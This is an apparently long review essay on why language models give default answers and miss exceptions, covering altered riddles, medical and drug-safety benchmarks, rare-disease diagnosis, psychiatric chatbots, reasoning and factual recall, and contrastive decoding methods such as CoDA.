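A reader who sees an altered puzzle might reasonably assume that the writer made a mistake. People often misquote riddles, and a helpful assistant should be able to answer the question they meant. The altered ant puzzle, for example, says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which is odd because they have nothing to choose between. In its explanation, one model interpreted this as meaning that they randomly pick a direction, and many people might have done the same.

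The scoring can also penalise sensible answers. In another *Phantom Recall* puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat in this version makes that unlikely. The official answer is that the dog is bald. A model that misses this may not have repeated a memorised solution. In the riddle study, the most helpful response might have been to answer the question as written and mention the original riddle, but the prompt required a single answer and the marking instructions gave no credit for two.

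These problems probably make the puzzle scores too low, but they don't explain most of the failures. People usually took the altered riddles at face value. Jang and colleagues also tested the objection directly by telling Qwen3-32B that the questions contained no typing errors. On altered questions from a mathematics competition, three versions of this hint raised the model's score from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below the 72.8% it had scored on the original questions. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the altered questions were harder, and the model may still have treated the changes as errors despite the hint.

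The objection hardly applies to some other tests. A question about a broken internet connection contains nothing that looks like a mistake, yet models still gave the usual advice. Pictures can't contain typing errors the way text can, although a model might treat a change as an editing mistake. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. People given the same warning scored 97.8%.

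A model that has good reason to suspect a mistake should still say so. If it answers 3/4 without explaining that it changed the ants' behaviour, the user can't tell that it answered a different question. A correction is also much less plausible in some documents than in a riddle. Someone might write "Sunday" for "Monday" by accident, but a zookeeper is unlikely to write "fruit" when they mean "meat".

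## What happens when a patient does not fit the usual pattern?

In medicine, missing an exception can hurt a patient, and so can suspecting exceptions too often. People with rare diseases typically wait four to eight years for a diagnosis, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Meanwhile, they may have unnecessary tests and get sicker without the right treatment.

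But doctors also do harm when they ignore how common a disease is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where about 1% of the women have cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, so only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. A doctor who treated every positive result as cancer would treat about 12 healthy women for every one with cancer. A medical model therefore has to rely on base rates until evidence about the patient outweighs them.

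### Details that rule out the usual diagnosis

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern. Their test, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which often suggests a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Other questions give a test result near the usual cutoff for treatment, then describe circumstances in which that cutoff doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information before acting.

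Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, while the best models scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1). When asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. The models also tended to be overconfident, repeating the same wrong answers when the researchers changed the patient's age by a few days and asked again.

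The physicians' lead is less secure than it looks, since only five took part and Kim and colleagues wrote the questions specifically to mislead models. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% and the physicians scored 36%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. The models tested date from around the end of 2024.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with more ordinary cases and newer models. They wrote 5,383 pairs of patient histories covering 49 diseases. The second history in each pair kept most of the first but replaced the decisive symptoms, so that a different disease was the right diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them.

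GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 54% of the original cases. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the original diagnosis 52% of the time and gave the new correct one 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its original diagnosis 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. The researchers had chosen cases where two diseases were almost equally likely, so a model that picked between those two at random would also repeat itself half the time. But it would give the new correct diagnosis the other half of the time, more often than GPT-5 did.

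In just over a third of its errors, GPT-5 did not mention the decisive symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom but gave it too little weight or explained it away. Models were especially likely to miss conditions such as early HIV infection and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), whose symptoms overlap with those of flu and anxiety.

### Warnings that no longer apply

A model can also repeat a common warning when it doesn't apply to the patient. Tramadol, a painkiller, can build up in people whose kidneys work poorly, so one guideline recommends a lower dose for older adults whose kidney function score is below 30. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked which of several painkillers needed a lower dose for a 73-year-old man with a score of 52. The right answer was "None of the above".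 Lingshu-32B, a medical model, reached that answer in its explanation, but then returned to the general concern about kidneys and answered tramadol.

The researchers tested 28 models on 284 ordinary questions about drug safety and 183 others, nearly all in pairs where one changed detail determined whether a rule applied. The rules weren't included in the questions, so answering correctly required prior knowledge of them.

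| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a changed detail | Pairs with both answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 28 models | 63.6% | 45.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |

Models were better at applying a warning when it became relevant (58%) than at dropping it when it no longer was (37%). Some of that gap may come from the answer options, since dropping a warning can mean choosing "None of the above", which models may choose less often. When models wrongly kept a warning, 86% of their explanations mentioned the changed detail, so most of these errors didn't come from missing it.

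Such mistakes seem much rarer when the prompt includes the rule. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), 0.8% of answers misapplied a cutoff, a contraindication or a rule for a particular group of patients when the prompt contained the relevant excerpt from a guideline, and 2.0% did when it contained the whole guideline. These percentages include answers about patients to whom no exception applied, so the error rate on exceptions alone could be higher. The questions also differed from those of Hou and colleagues, so the guideline text may not fully explain the lower error rate.

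### Rare diseases

A patient with a rare disease often has symptoms that usually mean something more common. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), language models were most accurate on diseases that affect between 1 and 9 people in 100,000, and their accuracy fell almost to zero for the rarest. A tool that looks up diseases by their symptoms did about equally well at every level of rarity, so the symptoms evidently contained information that the models failed to use. *MoBayes* (2026) found a similar contrast between a language model and a program that applies Bayes' rule to a table of symptoms. The paper attributes the language model's decline to how seldom medical text mentions rare diseases.

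A disease that is rare among patients can still be common in text. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, rare diseases made up 46% of a set of radiology teaching cases but only 9% of a set from real clinical practice. In the teaching set, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones. Teachers like unusual cases, so models may have read a lot about some diseases that few doctors see. Real records are probably harder. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested models on the hospital notes of 145 patients and found that even the best model diagnosed rare diseases poorly.

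Some failures come from missing knowledge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones that language models wrote from symptom databases. The published cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding the artificial cases raised this to 33% and made a smaller version of the model 7 percentage points more accurate on these diseases.

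Specialised training may also change how language models compare with older software. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that traditional tools still diagnosed more accurately than language models. But on 5,213 cases collected by Reese's group, RaDaR included the right disease in its top five suggestions 48% of the time, more often than the traditional tools it was compared with.

RaDaR also helped doctors in a randomised trial. The 76 physicians who finished it each diagnosed five cases, using either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Those with RaDaR got 49% right, compared with 28% for the others. But when they were wrong, they were highly confident 66% of the time, compared with 27% in the other group. Confident mistakes are a concern because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one. Together, these figures mean that confident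 mistakes made up 33% of all diagnoses with RaDaR and about 20% without it, even though there were fewer mistakes overall with RaDaR.

In a separate study of 113 patients' past records, RaDaR listed the right disease in 61% of cases before doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. However, it could name up to ten diseases at each visit, and every patient turned out to have a rare disease. The study therefore can't show how often RaDaR's suggestions would lead to needless tests for people with ordinary illnesses.

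### Changing the patient's sex and race

Stereotypes can act as defaults in medicine too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions, each in its original form and in six versions that opened by describing the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models' answers differed from their answers to the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

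GPT-4o mini, itself one of the six models tested, compared the explanations and flagged 3,128 for stereotyped reasoning. The flags cover 58% of the comparisons, and 1,932 of them fell into a category called "Other", so it may have been flagging almost any mention of the patient's group. It labelled 24 of the flags clinically dangerous. No clinician has checked the flags or the danger labels.

The changed answers are also hard to interpret. The models' wording was partly random, so some answers would probably have changed without any new description. The added phrase gave the patient's age as 45 unless the program found an age to keep, and in one case it introduced a 45-year-old man before a story about a 25-year-old woman. Finally, every model had the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six models' rates, but the paper reports 20.3% overall and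 the six rates average 36%. The study gives reasons to look for stereotyping in these models but doesn't reliably measure it.

In the same study, models had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. For example, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms doubles the right starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Only 25% of attempts succeeded, as judged by a largely automated process that again used GPT-4o mini. One DeepSeek model answered 82% of the original questions correctly but succeeded at only 10% of these changes. Most often, the change left the original answer correct. A model may be able to give the usual answer without being able to identify what would make a patient an exception to it, although some of the alternative answers may have been impossible to reach with a small change.

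### When nothing the model says is false

An answer can be wrong for an unusual patient even if it contains no false statement. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue that a chatbot's most likely reply suits the way most people use and understand words, but that some psychiatric patients understand them very differently.

In the main example, someone writes that a cartel is after them and asks what to do. For most people who write this, contacting the police or going into hiding would be sensible advice. But if the writer has paranoid schizophrenia and there is no cartel, the same advice may strengthen the delusion by treating it as true.

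Better fact-checking alone wouldn't fix this. Suppose a patient says that aliens have chosen them for a mission, and the chatbot correctly recognises a delusion. It still has to decide how to respond. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's feelings, gently question the belief or steer the conversation elsewhere. The right choice depends on how distressed the patient is and how much they trust the psychiatrist.

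Giving the model the patient's history largely solves the problem in the cartel example, because with the diagnosis in its prompt, the model no longer has to give the reply that suits the general public. Garcia and colleagues accept that more information would help, but they argue that some patients will be unusual even among people with the same diagnosis.

In one hypothetical case, a patient with anxiety and occasional paranoia panics when routines break down. Snow has closed the only nearby shop, the patient fears running out of medication, and the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. A chatbot with only the medical history might suggest calling the partner, which could make the patient feel more alone. It could ask what is wrong, but someone in crisis may not be able to explain, and a text chatbot can't see their face. Tracking the patient constantly would provide more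 information, but it could also make the paranoia worse.

This version of the argument is sound but weaker. It shows that a chatbot without the relevant facts will sometimes give bad advice, which is also true of a therapist on the phone. The examples are hypothetical, so they can't show how often such harm occurs.

A patient's history can itself create a new default. Someone with schizophrenia may really be in danger, and a model that treated every report of danger from such a patient as a delusion would miss that exception. A model may also be given the history and not use it. The models that Hou and colleagues tested often mentioned the decisive detail without using it in their answers. Those questions were about drugs, however, and neither study tested whether a psychiatric history changes a chatbot's advice in the right way.

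Garcia and colleagues propose approving chatbots for one group of patients and one setting at a time. A closely supervised chatbot might start with people who have mild depression or anxiety. Clinicians would review records of its conversations before anyone extended its use. Regulators could withdraw approval if new risks appeared.

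## Does thinking before answering bring the exception back?

Models often give the usual answer even when the exception is available in their weights or in the prompt. Letting them think first helps with stored facts they can't recall directly, but it can make things worse when the exception is already in the prompt.

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. It isn't obvious why thinking helps with recall, since a model can't work out where Oasis played their first gig in steps, as it can a sum.

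### Answers that a model rarely reaches without thinking

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three models that can answer with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference between the modes can't come from what the model has stored. The researchers used 1,000 varied questions from the SimpleQA-Verified test and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asked who made a product, which label a musician recorded for, who wrote a book or whom someone married.

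Gekhman and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right, for up to 100 answers. If a model gives the right answer in 3% of attempts, pass@1 is 3%, but pass@100 is about 95%. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both tests, often by more as k grew, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They conclude that thinking not only makes likely answers more likely but also brings out answers that would otherwise almost never appear.

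They combine the results for all values of k into one measure:

Ω = Σ k × (on<sub>k</sub> − off<sub>k</sub>)/off<sub>k</sub> ÷ Σ k

Here, on<sub>k</sub> and off<sub>k</sub> are the pass@k scores with and without thinking. The formula averages the relative improvement and gives more weight to larger values of k. Weaker models gained more on this measure, which the paper presents as a sign that they have more knowledge they can't easily reach. But a relative measure also favours models with low starting scores, since a rise from 10% to 20% counts five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

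Lucky guesses could explain some of the gain. A model that guessed evenly among 50 possible years would have an 87% chance of hitting the right one in 100 attempts, so thinking could raise pass@100 just by making guesses more varied. Luck is a less plausible explanation for questions about authors and spouses, which have far more possible answers, and thinking helped with those too. Thinking also raised accuracy on a single attempt.

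Breaking questions into parts also did not explain most of the gain from thinking. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions needed only one fact, and the gain was no larger on the more complex ones, though there were too few to rule out a difference.

### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons why thinking helps. The first is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so generating more tokens lets it process the question more before it answers.

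To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching thinking on. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

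The second reason is that thinking brings up related facts, which make the answer easier to recall. The researchers call this factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. They had another model list the facts in Gemini's thinking and remove any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. When they gave Gemini this list with thinking turned off, it did considerably better than with filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, the list worked as well as the full thinking, with much less text.

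For example, Gemini couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. Its thinking listed all ten kings. After the researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth, the remaining facts were still enough for it to answer correctly, while filler of the same length led it to name the seventh. (With the first nine kings in order, though, the model only had to recall who came next, which is a rather direct clue.)

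The paper attributes most of the benefit to related facts. On a single attempt, however, filler did almost as well as real thinking, which scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. The facts may therefore matter most for answers that a model reaches only occasionally.

### When a recalled fact is false

A model can also prime itself with something untrue. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each trace, the text from one round of thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the trace were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

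Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This suggests that false facts do some harm, but chance variation also pulls such slopes below 1, and some rates came from as few as ten traces. The true effect could be much smaller than the overall gap.

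Choosing only reasoning traces that contained facts, all of them correct, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This isn't very practical for answering questions, because a system that can search the web for every intermediate fact could search for the answer instead. It may be more useful in training, where developers could reward a model for recalling true facts before it answers.

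### Training a model to recall

Developers have mostly trained models to think about mathematics and code, which may not teach them to search their memory well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall even in models that already think by default, but only by an average of 0.8 percentage points across four models and two tests. GPT-5.2 went from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia and from 57.0% to 58.1% on questions people had typed into Google.

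The same words slightly lowered the other three models' scores in mathematics. Ma and Hewitt take this as evidence that models already reason about as well as they can in mathematics, but not when recalling facts. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because its mathematics score rose by 1.2 points.

Training made a larger difference. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model attempted each question from TriviaQA, a trivia test, eight times. An exact answer earned 1 point, and an answer that contained the right one among other words earned half a point, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The reward did not depend on the content of the thinking. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the original model's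 successful reasoning traces.

| Test | Original model | Trained on its successful traces | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

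The gains on other tests suggest that the model learned something general about recall. But they were much smaller than the gain on TriviaQA, and the SimpleQA gain could be due to chance. On a stricter measure that required the exact wording, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase came from the model learning to give short answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the original model was asked who Canada's first woman prime minister was and answered that the country had never had one. After training, it gave the name Kim Campbell, who served in 1993. Nearly all of Canada's prime ministers have been men, so the first answer could have come from that general pattern. The later answer shows that the model had stored the exception.

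What the model learned is less clear. Its thinking became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average for trivia, and didn't look consistently better. Often the model just reached the right name sooner. Ma and Hewitt's results therefore show that training can improve recall, but not that it does so by teaching models to explore related facts.

### Two ways to think about the kinkajou

Recalling related facts can lead toward an exception or away from it. Suppose a model has stored the kinkajou's diet, but too weakly to recall it directly. Here is an invented trace that would help:

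> The kinkajou lives in rainforest trees and comes out at night. It uses its long tongue to reach nectar. It often visits fig trees. So it mostly eats fruit.

The same model might instead start from the category:

> The kinkajou belongs to Carnivora, like cats and weasels. Carnivora have sharp teeth for killing prey. The kinkajou is active at night, so it probably hunts sleeping birds. So it mostly eats meat.

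If the model's components add up their support for each answer, small differences in what it recalls can decide the result. For example, if meat scores 3 and fruit 2.5 without thinking, meat is about 1.6 times as likely. In the first trace, the nectar and the figs might each add half a point to fruit, making it 1.6 times as likely as meat. In the second, the invented hunting might add a point to meat, the default answer, making it 4.5 times as likely as fruit instead of 1.6.

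Answering several times and taking the most common answer might not help. If the model found the fruit in 30% of its attempts, at least one of 15 answers would almost certainly be right, but "fruit" would be the majority answer only 5% of the time. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found that voting among up to 15 answers made little difference to accuracy for four of five models.

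A mistaken assumption can also make a search fail. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where thinking led a model to search for confirmation of an assumption, while a neutral query written without thinking found the answer. The model in the second trace might look up what kinkajous hunt instead of what they eat.

Prompting a model to consider other possibilities as it thinks may reduce this problem. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) had models try to discover hidden rules about numbers, and prompted some of them to consider opposites. For rules about order, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 60% to 72% and a smaller DeepSeek model's from 16% to 36%. It made no difference for rules about positive and negative numbers.

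### Facts the model never learned

If the exception isn't in the weights, the model can't recall it by thinking. Zhao and colleagues tested models on obscure facts from SimpleQA with thinking on and off. The models could also decline to answer, so the percentages of right and wrong answers don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Right, without and with thinking | Wrong, without and with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
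| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |

GPT-5 had evidently stored many facts that it couldn't retrieve without thinking. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, got no more answers right with thinking, probably because it hadn't stored the facts. But thinking made it decline to answer far more often, which is still an improvement.

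Most of the benefit came from a fairly short period of thinking. When Zhao and colleagues had 14 models think for longer, accuracy usually changed little, and several models gave more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points when its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined to answer after less thinking.

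In one trace, GPT-OSS-20B first suggested that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through short traces but only 17% of the way through long ones. This is weak evidence that the model settled on them sooner, because the long traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens.

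They also show mathematically why thinking can't supply a missing fact. For a question c with true answer A, the final answer R can't carry more information about A than the model p already does:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

If m answers are equally likely, it follows that:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; p | c) + log 2)/log m

For a birthday the model has never read, the information is zero and m is 365, so it must be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (The real figure for guessing is 99.7%, so the limit is a loose one.)

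The formula isn't useful for a choice between meat and fruit, because with two possible answers the limit is zero. Exceptions also differ from birthdays in that other facts may point to them. A model that had never read about the kinkajou's diet but knew about its long tongue might correctly work out that it doesn't live on meat. Thinking can therefore sometimes recover an exception that the training text never stated, but only if the model has learned something else that distinguishes the animal from its relatives.

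### Exceptions already in the prompt

When the prompt supplies the exception, the model doesn't need to recall it, and thinking may give it more chances to return to the rule. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this with lists of ten vehicles, each belonging to one of two groups. One feature predicted the group for eight of the vehicles, and the other two were exceptions. The model guessed each vehicle's group, learned whether it was right and went through the list again, with all the earlier answers still in its prompt. Each vehicle had its own licence plate, so the model could then get everything right by looking up the plates.

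| Model | Rounds needed, answering directly | Rounds needed, reasoning step by step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o still got only about eight of the ten right after 15 rounds, the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions. People make a similar mistake when psychologists ask them to explain such groupings, because explaining encourages them to look for a simple rule. Telling the models to match licence plates removed the disadvantage of reasoning step by step. These models are old and had no training in thinking at length, so the effect may not be the same size in current ones.

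Thinking can also lead a model to treat a new question as a familiar puzzle. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on such questions as they thought longer, and in their reasoning they often named the famous paradox and tried to apply its solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant text, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

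Three of the four models that Jang and colleagues tested on PuzzleTrivial likewise did much worse with thinking. The researchers also compared each paragraph of thinking with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, a growing share of paragraphs resembled the original solution as the thinking went on. Accuracy didn't suffer when a small share of the paragraphs resembled it, but fell sharply when more than about 40% did.

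Results vary across tests. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that thinking or a more structured prompt reliably improved results on their altered puzzles, though models still did worse than on the originals. In *BrainBench*, thinking improved answers to questions about what people meant but worsened answers to some questions about everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right.

Reasoning can also make it harder for models to discover an exception from examples. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gave models short records of games that followed both normal and unusual rules. Most models identified the normal rules over 90% of the time. On one unusual chess rule, models without built-in thinking, such as GPT-4o, scored 55–65%, while models trained to think scored below 25%. These were mostly different models,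 so thinking may not account for the whole gap.

Jin and colleagues describe how errors could build up with a simple formula:

e<sub>k</sub> = (1 − γα)e<sub>k−1</sub> − γε

Here, e<sub>k</sub> is the error after step k, γ is how much each step changes the model's view, α is how well the step addresses the real question, and ε is random error. Leaving out ε, if γ is 0.5 and α is 0.8, each step leaves 60% of the previous error, and five steps leave 8%. If the steps are misleading and α is −0.4, with γ still 0.5, the error grows by 20% with each step and is about two and a half times as large after five. The formula illustrates how thinking could correct or entrench a default, but it doesn't show how often each happens.

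Sometimes a model's default answer is right and thinking leads the model away from it. Gema and colleagues had models predict students' grades from their habits. Study time predicted grades best, but when Claude Opus 4 thought longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

### Treating a loose rule as a strict one

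Training in mathematics may also encourage models to read everyday statements too strictly. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. For some arguments, formal logic and ordinary judgement give different answers. For example, in standard logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", but few people would accept that inference.

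Models trained to think before answering accepted arguments like this almost every time. They did very well when formal logic and ordinary judgement agreed and much worse when the two differed. Related models without that training often came closer to ordinary judgement when told to reason step by step. Telling the thinking models to use common sense helped only partly, and two of them still followed formal logic about as often as ordinary judgement.

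None of these arguments involved a rule with exceptions, and a model asked what "follows" has some reason to apply formal logic. But the same tendency could lead models to read generics as universal statements. That would fit Kirkpatrick and Sterken's finding that models became less accurate when told to reason about generics step by step.

### Which missed exceptions thinking can fix

Thinking is most likely to help when the model has stored the exception but can't recall it directly. The evidence for this comes mainly from ordinary facts, because neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Ma and Hewitt scored exceptions separately. It may not carry over to exceptions, because an exception competes with a default answer that thinking may strengthen. If the model never learned the exception, thinking can usually only help it infer the answer from other facts or recognise that it doesn't know. If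 the exception is in the prompt, thinking doesn't reliably help, and a direct instruction to use the relevant detail may work better, as it did with the licence plates.

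## Can the suppressed answer be brought forward as the model writes?

Even when a model is about to give the default answer, the exception may be among its candidates for the next token. A program can try to bring the exception forward by estimating the model's default prediction and subtracting that from its prediction for the full question. This sometimes recovers the suppressed answer, but it can also penalise default answers that are correct.

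The idea comes from contrastive decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the original version, which subtracts a weak model's predictions from a strong model's. The weak model has mostly learned generic patterns, so the result is closer to what only the strong model has learned.

### Subtracting the default

CoDA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same 2025 paper as their log-linear law, needs only one model. It runs the model on the question and on a copy with one word masked, then scores each candidate:

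score(y) = log p(y|X) − log p(y|X′)

Here, p(y|X) is the probability of the candidate y after the full question, and p(y|X′) is its probability after the masked copy. The score is positive if the word makes the candidate more likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen chatbot was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning and named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose the probabilities for a similar question were as follows, treating each name as one token:

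| Candidate | Probability with "African" | Probability without it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A famous name that is wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.4 |
| A correct name | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.0 |

Normally, the wrong name is twice as likely as the correct one. After the subtraction, the correct name scores higher because its probability depends much more on the word "African".

The score ignores how likely a candidate is overall, so a nonsense word could win if its probability rose from 0.000001 to 0.0001. CoDA therefore discards any candidate less than 1% as likely as the top one, which here means any below 0.004. As a result, it can't recover an exception that the common pattern has pushed below that level.

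When a candidate passes this cut-off only with the full question, CoDA replaces its p(y|X′) with a stand-in, the lowest masked-copy probability among the candidates that the word made less likely. Suppose the correct name had a probability of 0.001 without "African", which is below the masked copy's cut-off of 0.006. If the stand-in were 0.02, the correct name would score 2.3 and still win. But if the famous name were the only candidate that "African" made less likely, the stand-in would be 0.60. The correct name would then score −1.1 and lose, even though it depends on "African" more than before.

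### Finding the ignored word

CoDA also has to identify which word has too little influence on the model's answer. It masks one token at a time and adds up the negative scores of the candidates that the token makes less likely. It then adds a bonus for candidates that pass the cut-off only with the full question.

The paper is inconsistent about what the total means. It describes the negative scores as evidence of overshadowing and the bonus as evidence of escape from it, but treats a positive total as the sign of overshadowing. In the table's example, the total is −0.4, so by the stated rule the model isn't ignoring "African" and CoDA would have nothing to correct. The formula for the subtraction is clear, but anyone reproducing the whole method would have to guess whether a positive or negative total indicates overshadowing.

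The group had tried a similar method in its 2024 paper on overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues removed each token in turn to predict whether the model was about to make an error, and reported an F1 score of up to 82%. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The method scored 82% with Llama 2 7B on random tokens, when there were 100 common statements for every rare one. On questions about people's gender and the times and places of events, F1 ranged from 42% to 73%.

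On questions about celebrities, the detector scored 64–74%. The models got 81–86% of those questions wrong, so if the researchers tested the detector on the same questions, a program that always predicted an error would have scored about 90%.

Subtracting the default lowered the error rates by 11–39% in relative terms. For example, Llama 2 13B's rate on the celebrity questions fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. Simpler remedies were less effective. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt slightly raised the error rate on the celebrity questions for two of the three models and lowered it for the third.

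### How much CoDA helped

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and with several other methods, including DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers of the same model. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on three of the seven tasks: MemoTrap's altered proverbs, NQ-Swap's altered passages, and questions about when invented events happened.

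| Method | Llama: proverbs | Llama: passages | Llama: events | Mistral: proverbs | Mistral: passages | Mistral: events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 28.8% | 8.5% | 41.4% | 31.3% | 12.6% | 39.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.1% | 19.2% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 19.5% | 37.0% |
| Self-consistency | 27.6% | 9.4% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 11.4% | 37.9% |
| DoLa | 32.5% | 13.8% | 53.6% | 34.9% | 15.9% | 51.0% |
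| CoDA | 41.9% | 26.8% | 65.0% | 42.5% | 27.7% | 61.2% |

CoDA did best on all seven tasks with both models. The paper's headline gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 percentage points are the largest single improvements on each of its three datasets. The average gain across the seven tasks was between 14 and 15 points for each model. It was about 9 points on MemoTrap's four tasks and 22–28 points on the two tasks the researchers built to produce overshadowing.

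Even with CoDA, both models got nearly three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong. The method also worked less well when the common pattern was more dominant, which is when it is most needed.

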